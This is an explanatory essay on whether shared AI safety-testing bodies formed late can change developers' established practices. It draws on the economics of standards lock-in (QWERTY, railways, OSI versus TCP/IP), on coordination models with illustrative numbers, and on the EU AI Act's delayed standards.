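# When AI developers form shared safety-testing and standards bodies, and whether late ones can change established practice

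## What shared testing bodies do and how a company's practice becomes entrenched

Competing companies sometimes set up a shared body to test their products and write safety standards for them. Several AI developers want to do this for their most capable models. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a shared standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). All three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models, and each already has a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The planned body would mainly set practical benchmarks for commitments the three have already made in public, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*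 (2026). The companies' practices would predate the body, so it is an open question whether the body can change them or only write them into a standard.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' rules for deciding when a model is dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026. It had deferred the question in the previous version and then dropped the category, although it continued testing. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold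 but not Google DeepMind's. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the companies often rely on tests that they keep in house.

### Four kinds of body

A consortium is a body that competing companies set up and fund to do shared work, in this case safety testing and standards. The Frontier Model Forum has filled this role in AI since 2023. A formal standards organisation is a recognised body that writes standards through an open process and by consensus. For example, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the EU's AI Act. A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers and investment firms and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

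A de facto standard is a practice that has become the norm through use, so it needs no organisation to set it. AI companies' safety frameworks began this way. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September. Governments took up the idea later. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and California has since written the requirement into law.

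These bodies differ most in what they can do to a company that refuses to comply. A consortium can do little, because members can leave. Formal standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled broker loses most of its business.

The 2026 plan does not fit neatly into any of these types. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modeled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. FINRA's power over its members comes from the law and the government agency that oversees it, so a body without that backing is a consortium.

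### Three kinds of standard

A compatibility standard makes parts fit together, as with plugs and sockets. A test-method standard makes results comparable, so two laboratories that follow it should get the same reading from the same model. A safety-level standard sets how much risk is acceptable. Anterola and colleagues want to combine test-method and safety-level standards. They use "harmonisation" to mean a common minimum and a shared measurement procedure, with every company free to be stricter.

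Much of what economists know about changing a settled standard comes from compatibility cases, and it applies only partly to AI safety testing. A plug that fits no socket is useless, so an owner who wants to change plugs hesitates only because others may not follow. Economists call it excess inertia when everyone would gain by switching together but no one will go first. A credible announcement or a common switching date can be enough to end it.

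A weak safety practice may benefit the company that uses it. The company releases its models sooner, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. If its rivals are careful, it also free rides on the public trust that their care has earned. A common date for changing practice gives such a company no reason to change. Anterola and colleagues instead expect its rivals to come under pressure and loosen their own rules to match the weakest. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

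Every developer gains something from test results that others can interpret, but a developer that expects to look bad on a common test has reason to keep its own. The choices involved in designing a test are also less technical than they appear. In the policy excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI compares a model's help to someone trying to make biological weapons with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" the attack. Three laboratories could therefore run an identical trial and still disagree on whether the model had crossed a risk threshold.

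Some arithmetic shows where method stops and level begins. For each route of attack, Anterola and colleagues estimate expected yearly harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from one success. The added harm from AI is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, summed over all routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, that 2% succeed and that each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is $20 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm becomes $45 million, and the model has added $25 million. A shared hacking test can narrow the estimate of P. It leaves N and h to other evidence, and no test result settles whether $25 million a year is too much.

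The method is also at an early stage. The parameter values in the cyber model are the researchers' illustrative guesses, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to support any number. A body formed now would probably find it easier to agree on how to measure than on what threshold to set.

### What makes a safety practice hard to replace

A practice is entrenched when a company would lose a lot by replacing it, even with a better one. The company's switching cost is what it loses by replacing its own practice with a shared one. In safety testing, these losses come from several sources, some more serious than others.

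Money is an obvious reason for a company to keep its existing tests. A developer's tests for biological risk can include trials with human novices, automated laboratory-planning tasks and question sets written with specialists. METR describes Anthropic using most of these on a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A working pipeline costs little to keep running, but a replacement has to be built from nothing. That makes switching expensive even if the company ignores, as it should, the money it has already spent and cannot recover.

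Changing a test also means that new results can't be compared directly with old ones. OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" for biological risk and later described versions of its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Those two assessments show a trend only if they use the same scale. Outside graders have the same reason to keep their measures stable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly grading of developers, kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added only two, so that readers could follow each company over time.

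Public commitments bind companies less than one might expect. A company that rewrites a promise invites the charge of backing out, but the text of a framework is still easy to change, at least to loosen the rules. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger line. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", criticism the companies were evidently willing to accept.

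Legal exposure may entrench a company's practice more firmly. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework of its own. A company whose framework describes its old test would risk breaking the law if it switched to a shared test before revising the document. Cautious lawyers will probably prefer wording that is hard to breach, which is a poor starting point for a precise common standard.

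Routines also entrench a company's practice. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models from which the company derives its thresholds. If an outside body supplied the thresholds, that group would lose part of its job, and its members would have to learn to defend numbers they did not choose. This could slow the change even if nobody tried to obstruct it.

Some practices become entrenched because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, called this process the normalisation of deviance. An organisation departs from a safety norm, no disaster follows, and after enough repetitions its members regard the departure as normal. Engineers had seen and recorded erosion of the shuttle's O-ring seals for years. Each safe flight counted as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. Eventually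 the burden of proof shifted from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to delay, who had to show that the launch was unsafe. The people involved were competent and sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the same conditions hold at AI companies. They name four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, divisions and reporting lines that keep warnings from decision-makers, and the slow weakening of independent oversight. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, the model seems safe and the tests seem adequate.

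What a new model is compared with can add to the drift. Many frameworks compare it with AI systems already in use, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risk. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every model passes, even if the total increase over five generations is large. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, guards against this.

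Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no proof that AI companies have drifted in this way. Revised policies and departing safety staff are consistent with drift, but also with companies simply learning. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether changes follow new safety information, which would indicate learning, or competitors' moves, which would indicate drift. The loosened pause pledges, some of which now depend on what rivals do, suggest drift by this test. Yet a company that openly ties its promise to its rivals' conduct has made a calculation, while Vaughan's concept describes people who no longer notice that they are departing from anything. The pledges are therefore better evidence of competitive pressure than of normalised deviance in her sense. The concept is also harder to apply to AI developers because NASA had mature procedures to drift from, while they mostly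 have their own recent habits. A late consortium could easily adopt those habits as its standard.

Commercial advantage is the hardest obstacle. A developer with loose or vague thresholds can release quickly and still claim commitments much like its competitors', as long as nobody can compare the thresholds. A strict developer may also have a reason to hold back, since some of these companies market themselves partly on safety, and a common minimum standard would make it harder for them to stand out. A shared body can pay for a common pipeline, and it can run old and new tests side by side for a year so that earlier results can still be compared with later ones. It has no similar remedy for a member that profits from the differences between developers' standards.

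### Telling early from late

A shared testing or standards body is early if it forms before most leading companies have built and committed themselves to their own practices, and late if it forms afterwards. The industry's age is a poor guide, because a body formed ten years in can still be early if no company has settled on a practice.

Two counts give a rough measure of this. The first is the share of leading developers with a published framework. METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, twelve companies had published one (METR, 2025), and the number was the same that December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares those twelve with the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, which gives a share of 60%. Of the nine leading companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, five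 had published a framework (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full one. By this measure, a body founded at the end of 2026 would be narrowly late for the field and clearly late for its three founders, which all had frameworks by August 2024.

The second count is the number of models each company has released under its framework. One would have to compile it from the reports that developers publish with their models. This count matters because a company may publish a policy before releasing any model under it. Magic, a smaller developer, promised in its policy to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models. A company at that stage has little established practice to give up, whereas one that has taken ten models through the same procedure has a series of results, trained staff and precedents.

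A field can be late on one practice and early on another. All twelve policies in METR's comparison had some provision for accountability and nine set capability thresholds, but only seven addressed how to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A shared body would still find practice on that last point fairly unsettled, though this is changing. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies had committed to minimum internal standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each founder of the planned body will therefore be developing more of its own practice in the months when the body is due to start.

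There are four main views on how much the timing of a shared body matters. The first is that rivals should form one early, when agreement is easy because nobody has much to give up. The second is that they should wait, because a standard that companies write before anyone knows which tests work may entrench the wrong ones. The third is that timing matters little, because companies change settled practice when a law, an insurer, a large customer or an accident forces them to. The fourth is that late bodies mainly protect their founders. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere made a similar charge in September 2026, when he accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

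## The case for forming a shared body early

People who want competitors to form a shared body early begin by observing that practices become established whether or not anyone chooses them. Every developer needs some way to test its models, so it builds one, and after a few years the field has nearly as many methods as companies. Adopting a common method before then requires little change from each company, but later, companies may keep their own methods even if all would be better off switching, a problem economists call excess inertia. Most of the theory behind this view comes from economists who studied how one technology beats another.

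### How early choices become fixed

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled technologies with increasing returns to adoption, which become more valuable to each new user as more people use them. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the payoffs from a version Arthur published in 1989. Technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. After 30 adoptions each, both would be worth 13. After 90 each, B would be worth 31 and A 19.

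But users arrive one at a time, and the first one chooses A because 10 is more than 4. By the time later users choose, A has improved and B has not, so they choose A too. Each choice is sensible at the time, but the population ends up with the worse technique.

The date matters because the subsidy needed to persuade the next user to take B grows as more people choose A. With the same numbers, it is just over 6 for the first user and just over 15 after 90 people have chosen A. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already warned that ordinary policies, which change incentives slightly, cannot always shift market shares once they are locked in.

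The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to an early typewriter whose typebars kept jamming. Its inventor, Christopher Sholes, rearranged the keys to reduce the problem. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but by David's estimate, the United States still had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon found ways to avoid the jamming altogether, and some offered a layout whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

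Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used the QWERTY layout from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices used. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was becoming the industry's standard, just as better engineering removed the original reason for the layout.

David named three causes. The first was what he called technical interrelatedness, meaning that keyboards and typists' skills had to match. The second was an economy of scale, because each new user of a layout made it cheaper for the others to use. The third was that the investment in training was nearly irreversible, because a typist who had learned one layout could not easily learn another.

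### The dispute over QWERTY

Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputed the story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), finding almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments, which suggested that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard would pay for itself within ten days.

*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) retold the two critics' findings for a general audience. The Navy's report had averaged the first four and last four tests for typists who stayed on QWERTY, which shrank their apparent improvement, but used only the first and last tests for those who learned Dvorak. August Dvorak, who owned the patent, had apparently run the experiment himself, according to Earle Strong, who later ran a rival test for the US government. In Strong's test, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain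 their old speed on the new keyboard. After that they improved more slowly than a matched group that had kept QWERTY.

According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to the theory, arguing that people can avoid a bad outcome if they can foresee it and coordinate. In Arthur's example, a company that owned technique B could sell it below cost to early users and recover the money later. If nobody does this, switching may cost more than it is worth. Laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan support this objection. They found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product and concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) found that QWERTY and its national variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

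Puffert, who defends the idea of lock-in, replies that the critics never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. The critics argued that typewriter makers could have trained typists on other layouts, but did not show that they did so in the years that mattered. He adds that industries often settle on a technique before anyone knows what the alternatives would be worth, so they lack the foresight that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on.

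The critics have the stronger argument about whether QWERTY is a bad keyboard. But an early shared body can be worthwhile even if industries rarely get stuck with bad standards, because changing a settled practice takes a lot of work. Strong's test is good evidence of this, since his typists needed about 100 hours to regain their original speed. The critics' remedy also depends on someone owning the better technique and profiting from its spread. Few people could profit that way from a common test for dangerous capabilities, so a consortium would have to persuade the first users instead.

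Railways are a closer comparison with AI testing, because they ended up with several incompatible standards. George Stephenson, who built early British railways, kept the track width he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly preferred wider track, Puffert notes, yet Stephenson's width is now used on more than half of the world's routes. Other regions used other widths. A railway company that had already laid its track was reluctant to change unless its neighbours changed too, so conversion required an agreement as well as money. AI developers with separate safety frameworks are in roughly the same position.

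### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a similar problem for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls managing fast-moving AI risks a classic case of this dilemma.

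The dilemma gives only qualified support for early action, because early rules rest on poor knowledge. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Developers can follow this advice by founding a shared body before they write its standards. They could agree at the outset on who decides, how they will share test results and how often they will revise a method, and leave the thresholds open until they know more. This is probably the most defensible version of the case for forming a body early, because companies would commit to a procedure before they had many established practices of their own to protect.

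### Why nobody wants to go first

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's 1985 paper *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* showed how an industry can fail to make a change that all its members want. In their model, firms are using an old standard when a new one appears. A firm's payoff depends on which standard it uses and how many others use the same one. The firms decide in turn whether to switch, and none can switch back.

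If the firms know one another's payoffs and all would gain from switching together, the industry does not get stuck through excess inertia. Once every other firm has switched, the last firm will follow because it gains by doing so. The firm before it can predict this, so it will switch too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first firm can switch safely.

Farrell and Saloner then modeled two firms that can switch in either of two periods, each unsure how much the other likes the new standard. A very keen firm switches in the first period, whatever the other does. A firm that strongly dislikes the new standard never switches. A firm in between waits, and switches in the second period only if the other has already done so. If both firms are in between, both wait and end up keeping the old standard, even if both would have gained from switching together.

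They also considered what happens if firms can announce their intentions first. Two firms that mildly favor switching then learn that they agree, and both switch. But announcements can make matters worse when firms disagree, because a reluctant firm that would have followed a leader can declare its opposition in advance, and the leader may then decide not to move. A consortium gives its members a place to make such announcements, so it will work best among companies that already want roughly the same thing.

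An example with invented numbers shows how switching costs change the problem. Five AI developers each value their own testing practice at 10. A shared practice is worth 8, plus 1.5 for each other developer that adopts it, less a switching cost *s*. With *k* other adopters, a developer that switches gets

8 + 1.5*k* − *s*

and one that does not switch keeps 10.

| Switching cost | No others adopt | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
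|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | 8 | 9.5 | 11 | 12.5 | 14 |
| *s* = 1 | 7 | 8.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 13 |
| *s* = 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 11 |
| *s* = 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |

Developers that have not yet built anything have a switching cost of 0. Even then, one developer would not adopt the shared practice alone, because it would get 8 instead of 10. But if three adopted it together, each would get 11, and the other two would then gain by joining. If the switching cost *s* is 1, three developers acting together break even, and all five end up with 13 each if the other two follow.

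At *s* = 3 a developer gains only if all four of the others adopt, when its payoff is 11 instead of 10. If a developer considering going first believes that each of the others has an 80% chance of following, it expects 3.2 followers and a payoff of 9.8, so it doesn't adopt. If all five reason this way, each gets 10 instead of 11. Going first is worthwhile only if the chance that each rival follows is at least a third at *s* = 0, half at *s* = 1 and five-sixths at *s* = 3. The developers need a body that can get all five to commit together. This is difficult because a single refusal leaves the other four with 9.5 each, and a developer that knows this can refuse to join unless the standard is weakened.

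At *s* = 5, coordination no longer helps, because if all five switch, each gets 9, which is less than it would have got by keeping its own practice. A shared body could succeed only by changing the payoffs, for example by paying part of the switching cost.

In this example, a late body has a harder job than an early one but can still succeed unless the switching cost exceeds 4. The case for forming a body early therefore depends on how close real developers have come to that threshold.

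### The argument applied to AI

In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) made an early proposal for shared bodies in generative AI. They wanted companies to join consortia that would audit their models, monitor the models' effects, set transparency standards and build shared tools. They were concerned mainly about damage to the stock of public information on the internet, and less about catastrophic accidents. They argued that companies acting separately rarely protect a shared resource, and that a consortium could help establish good practice because the technology was still young. Their example was the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets common standards for the web and began when the web was new.

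The proposal appeared in March 2023, six months before the first safety framework, so a body founded promptly would have been early. Huang and Siddarth added the condition that the people setting the standards should not all come from the companies concerned.

The W3C offers only limited support for forming a shared body early. Its standards are mostly for compatibility, and a browser maker that ignores them risks showing broken pages. An AI developer that ignores a common safety test faces no similar risk to how its product works. Starting early also didn't give the W3C lasting authority. In 2004 people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up a separate group to develop HTML, the language of web pages, and in 2019 the W3C agreed to leave that standard to the group.

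Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, gives developers a different reason to cooperate. They share a reputation, so an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt all of them. American nuclear operators set up their joint safety institute only after that accident. AI developers already have the same motive, so they don't need to wait for a disaster to form a shared body.

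But Trout does not expect the motive to be enough. Trout favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the few large developers it would cover, and says one is unlikely to appear unless governments require developers to carry insurance.

### Whether safety practices behave like keyboards

The five-developer example assumes that a shared practice becomes more valuable to its users as others adopt it, which is fairly plausible for test methods. Trout notes that companies do too little safety research because it has large upfront costs and rivals benefit from the results. Five developers that use the same test can split the cost of building it. Outside evaluators might also play the part typists played for QWERTY. If more developers use a method, more evaluators learn it, and each developer can find a qualified evaluator more cheaply. Customers and governments can also compare results across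 companies. A developer has to use the common method to get most of these benefits.

Stricter safety levels are different, because a developer can free ride on them. Suppose that of the 1.5 in the example, only 0.5 goes to developers that use the shared practice, and the other 1 reaches every developer through greater public trust. At *s* = 1, five adopters still get 13 each. But a developer that stays out while the other four adopt gets 14, its usual 10 plus 4. The same is true for every developer, so all five stay out and get 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better communication does not solve it, because each developer would stay out even if it were certain that the rest would join.

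Starting earlier helps only a little with common limits on risk. Even with no switching cost, the fifth developer gets 14 whether it joins or not. Keeping it in would require a penalty, which a consortium usually can't impose. The case for forming a shared body early is therefore much stronger for common measurement than for common limits on risk.

The case for forming a shared body early also assumes that switching standards gets harder over time. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) gives one reason to expect this. When users of an old standard have to change gradually, those who switch first bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with the rest. For a developer, much of that disadvantage would be losing the ability to compare its results with rivals' and with its own earlier ones, and the loss would grow with every model it had tested the old way.

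The keyboard's history is more mixed. David points out that switching layouts became more expensive for typists but cheaper for typewriter makers, whose newer machines could take any layout. Makers of other keyboards changed to QWERTY because that was cheaper than retraining typists. According to Reason, the soldering needed to change a machine's layout in the 1930s cost only about $5. In AI companies, the software that runs a test is probably more like the machine, and the staff who interpret the results and defend the thresholds are more like the typists. A body formed late may easily replace the software but still struggle to change how a company decides that a model is safe.

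Safety tests also need replacing sooner than keyboards do. Once every new model passes a test, or its questions leak into training data, the company has to replace it, and adopting a shared test then takes little more work than writing another of its own. Switching to a shared test probably gets harder as a company tests more models with the same method, then easier when it retires that method. A late body therefore has repeated chances to introduce a common test, if it has one ready when a company is replacing its own.

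Even when companies replace their safety tests, a shared body formed late may have less chance to change established practice than it seems. Railways faced a similar constraint. No equipment from Stephenson's day is still running, but companies replaced track and wagons at different times, so each new part had to fit the old ones. A new safety test likewise has to fit the thresholds and safeguards that the company wrote for the previous test. A body that offers only a replacement test could therefore leave the rest of the company's safety framework unchanged.

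Forming a shared body early also helps because few companies can yet be sure which of them will dominate, and this advantage would remain even if switching costs never rose. A company that might end up leading or trailing has reason to accept rules it could tolerate in either position. Once it knows its position, it will bargain for rules that suit it. Farrell and Klemperer find in *Coordination and Lock-In* that dominant firms with many existing users often profit more from incompatibility than from a common standard.

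## The case for waiting until good practice is known

People who favour waiting think that if companies write a standard before they know which safety tests work, they may either adopt it and be left with a poor method or find it useless and ignore it. On this view, developers should try different methods separately and agree on a common one once experience has shown which is best.

### The gap between research and investment

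David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped develop the Internet, advised writing a standard in the lull between the first burst of research on a subject and the commercial investment that follows. Andrew Tanenbaum explains Clark's theory in his textbook *Computer Networks*, in a passage reposted online as *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014). In the theory, a graph of activity around a new subject has two humps, which Clark called elephants. The first is research, with papers and meetings. The second, which is larger, is investment by companies that discover the subject after the research dies down.

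If work on a standard starts before the research is finished, the people writing it may understand the subject poorly and produce a bad one. If work starts after companies have invested in different approaches, they will ignore the standard. And if investment follows closely behind research, there is too little time between the two to write a good standard that companies will adopt.

This is a rule of thumb with no data behind it. It also gives only limited support to waiting, because the dip ends when investment begins, and someone waiting for the research to settle has to guess when that will be. In AI there is hardly any dip, since companies are spending heavily on models while researchers are still working out how to test them.

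### OSI and the Internet protocols

The textbook's example is a contest between two sets of protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange data. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) came from ISO, a formal standards organisation. TCP/IP, which the Internet still uses, came from researchers working for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

The TCP/IP and OSI camps began as one group, according to the historian Andrew Russell's *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013). Researchers from the United States, Britain and France formed the group in 1972 to agree on an international standard. Three years later they submitted a proposal to the international committee for telephone and telegraph standards, which rejected it as too risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and went to ARPA, where he and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors. Many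 of the others joined the committee that ISO set up for OSI in 1977.

ISO's committee specified its system, OSI, before building it. The chairman, Charles Bachman, started with a reference model that divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as e-mail at the top. The protocols for each layer were to come later, and every proposal had to pass through four stages of drafting. Delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting in 1978, and all had commercial interests or favourite projects to advance. Telephone engineers wanted computers to set up a connection before sending data, as in a phone call, while computer researchers wanted to send each packet independently. The committee included options for both, which made OSI larger and more complex. ISO published the reference model in 1984 and the detailed standards after that.

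The model also took little account of what already worked. According to Cisco's *The Elements of Networking Style*, the protocols then running between computers on ARPA's network did not fit the versions of the model that ISO considered from 1977 to 1979.

The Defense Department published its standards for TCP/IP in 1980. ARPA helped pay researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 the department stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected.

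Governments still expected OSI to win. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy computers that used it, starting in August 1990. But usable products were slow to appear. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, who supported OSI, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Tanenbaum writes that vendors already selling TCP/IP products did not want to support a second system until they had to, and each waited for the others to go first. This was excess inertia, and by the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the de facto standard.

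### Why running code won

In July 1992 Clark spoke to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the Internet's standards. His slides, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992), describe OSI as "the standards elephant of yesterday" and contain a line that became the engineers' motto, "We believe in: rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus let a proposal go ahead despite a few objections. Running code meant someone had built what was proposed and shown that it worked. In *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), Russell argues that the phrase expressed both the engineers' political and technical values.

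According to a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Ken Olsen's impact on the Internet*, the IETF wanted each protocol to have several implementations that worked together, and it moved protocols slowly from experimental to recommended to mandatory. This let its engineers find mistakes before anyone had to follow the standard. OSI's delegates spent much of their time on the text, and even argued over whether to write "you will comply" or "you should comply".

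But TCP/IP had other advantages. Companies could implement it for free, while ISO sold its standards on paper, one copy at a time. In a 2013 mailing-list thread, *OSI: The Internet That Wasn't*, Noel Chiappa wrote that Russell's article gave too much weight to the standards process. TCP/IP had a head start in deployment, and a network with more users is more useful to join. Technical quality may have mattered less than the engineers believed, since *OSI - a critique*, a University of Cambridge page, maintains that OSI's protocols could run almost as efficiently as TCP/IP. TCP/IP's designers also had fewer people to please. Dave Crocker's *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026) quotes a message summarising Russell's later view that OSI's governance was in some ways more open, while the Internet's designers had only one customer, the Defense Department.

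OSI is therefore good evidence against spending years on a specification without building anything, but weaker evidence for waiting. If ISO had started in 1985 instead of 1977, it would have known more about networks but also faced a rival with far more users. OSI's slow pace probably harmed it more than its early start did.

The later history of TCP/IP, the winning side, also shows a danger in putting off a proper standard. Richard Bennett (2011) recalls in *The Internet Plan* that engineers in the late 1970s and early 1980s expected to discard TCP/IP once they had some experience with it. They knowingly took shortcuts, including in the design of Internet addresses, but the mature successor they expected never came.

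By 1992 those addresses needed revision, and several leaders of the Internet community recommended considering an OSI protocol. Russell describes a revolt in which the engineers rejected the idea as heresy. Crocker, who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that a gross mischaracterisation in his reply in the 2013 thread. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance. In his account, the engineers' frustration came to a head because a senior board had selected it before they had finished comparing the candidates. The IETF defined its own replacement, IPv6, in 1996, and in 2013 it carried about 1% of Internet traffic.

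### Committees, markets and money

In *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988), Farrell and Saloner considered two firms that each prefer their own standard but would rather share the other's than have none in common. In a market, each firm either commits irreversibly to its own standard or waits. If one commits, the other follows. If both commit at the same moment, they end up with incompatible standards. In a committee, the firms negotiate before either commits, and talks continue until one gives way.

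They found that a committee reaches agreement more often but takes longer, and that on balance the firms do better with it. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a firm gets 3 if both use its standard, 2 if both use the other's and 0 if they split, and that each round of delay costs 10% of the value. In the market, let *p* be the chance that a firm commits in any round. With two identical firms, *p* settles where committing and waiting are worth the same:

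3(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.9 × 3(1 − *p*)

The left side is the value of committing, which yields 3 if the rival waits. The right side is the value of waiting, which yields 2 if the rival commits and otherwise leads to another round. The solution is *p* ≈ 0.42. In the committee, the firms toss a coin if both concede at once, and a similar calculation gives each firm about a 19% chance of conceding in any round.

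| | Average number of rounds | Chance of ending with two standards | Expected value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1.5 | 26% | 1.75 |
| Committee | 2.9 | 0% | 2.09 |

Farrell and Saloner also found that a mixture of committee and market can work better than either alone. The firms negotiate, but either can go ahead alone if the talks drag on. Negotiating makes a split less likely than in the market, and the talks end sooner because either firm might move first. The IETF worked somewhat like this, because engineers could deploy a protocol while they were still discussing it.

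The model assumes that firms already know what each standard is worth, so it leaves out the main reason for waiting. It applies best to developers that have several workable tests and disagree about which to share. For them, it suggests forming a consortium while each member keeps using and publishing its own tests.

Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) examined how the IETF changed as commercial interest in the Internet grew, using data on its proposals from 1993 to 2003, when agreeing on a standard was taking longer and longer. Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of participation in each working group's e-mail discussions that came from company addresses. He then compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF published only as information or experiments, which gave companies less to fight over.

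Proposed standards took longer when companies were more involved, but the other documents did not show the same delay. Greater technical difficulty would probably have slowed both, so Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from a standard. A company that has built a product around one proposal has reason to hold out for it.

Simcoe's finding counts against waiting, because as companies learn which methods work, they also come to have more to lose from the choice. The IETF at least had its procedures and habits in place before most of the money arrived. A consortium founded after its members had valuable products would face conflicts over which methods to adopt from its first meeting. In AI safety testing, members would be defending release dates and reputations more than product designs, but they would have similar reasons to hold out.

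### Europe's standards for AI

The EU's AI Act shows that a standard can come both too early and too late. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and relies on formal standards organisations to fill in the details. A company that follows one of the resulting "harmonised standards" is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025.

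By early 2026 only one of the seven main standards, on quality management, had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which a draft goes out for comment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other six were working drafts that had not yet reached that stage. CEN and CENELEC planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable enquiry vote, and aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

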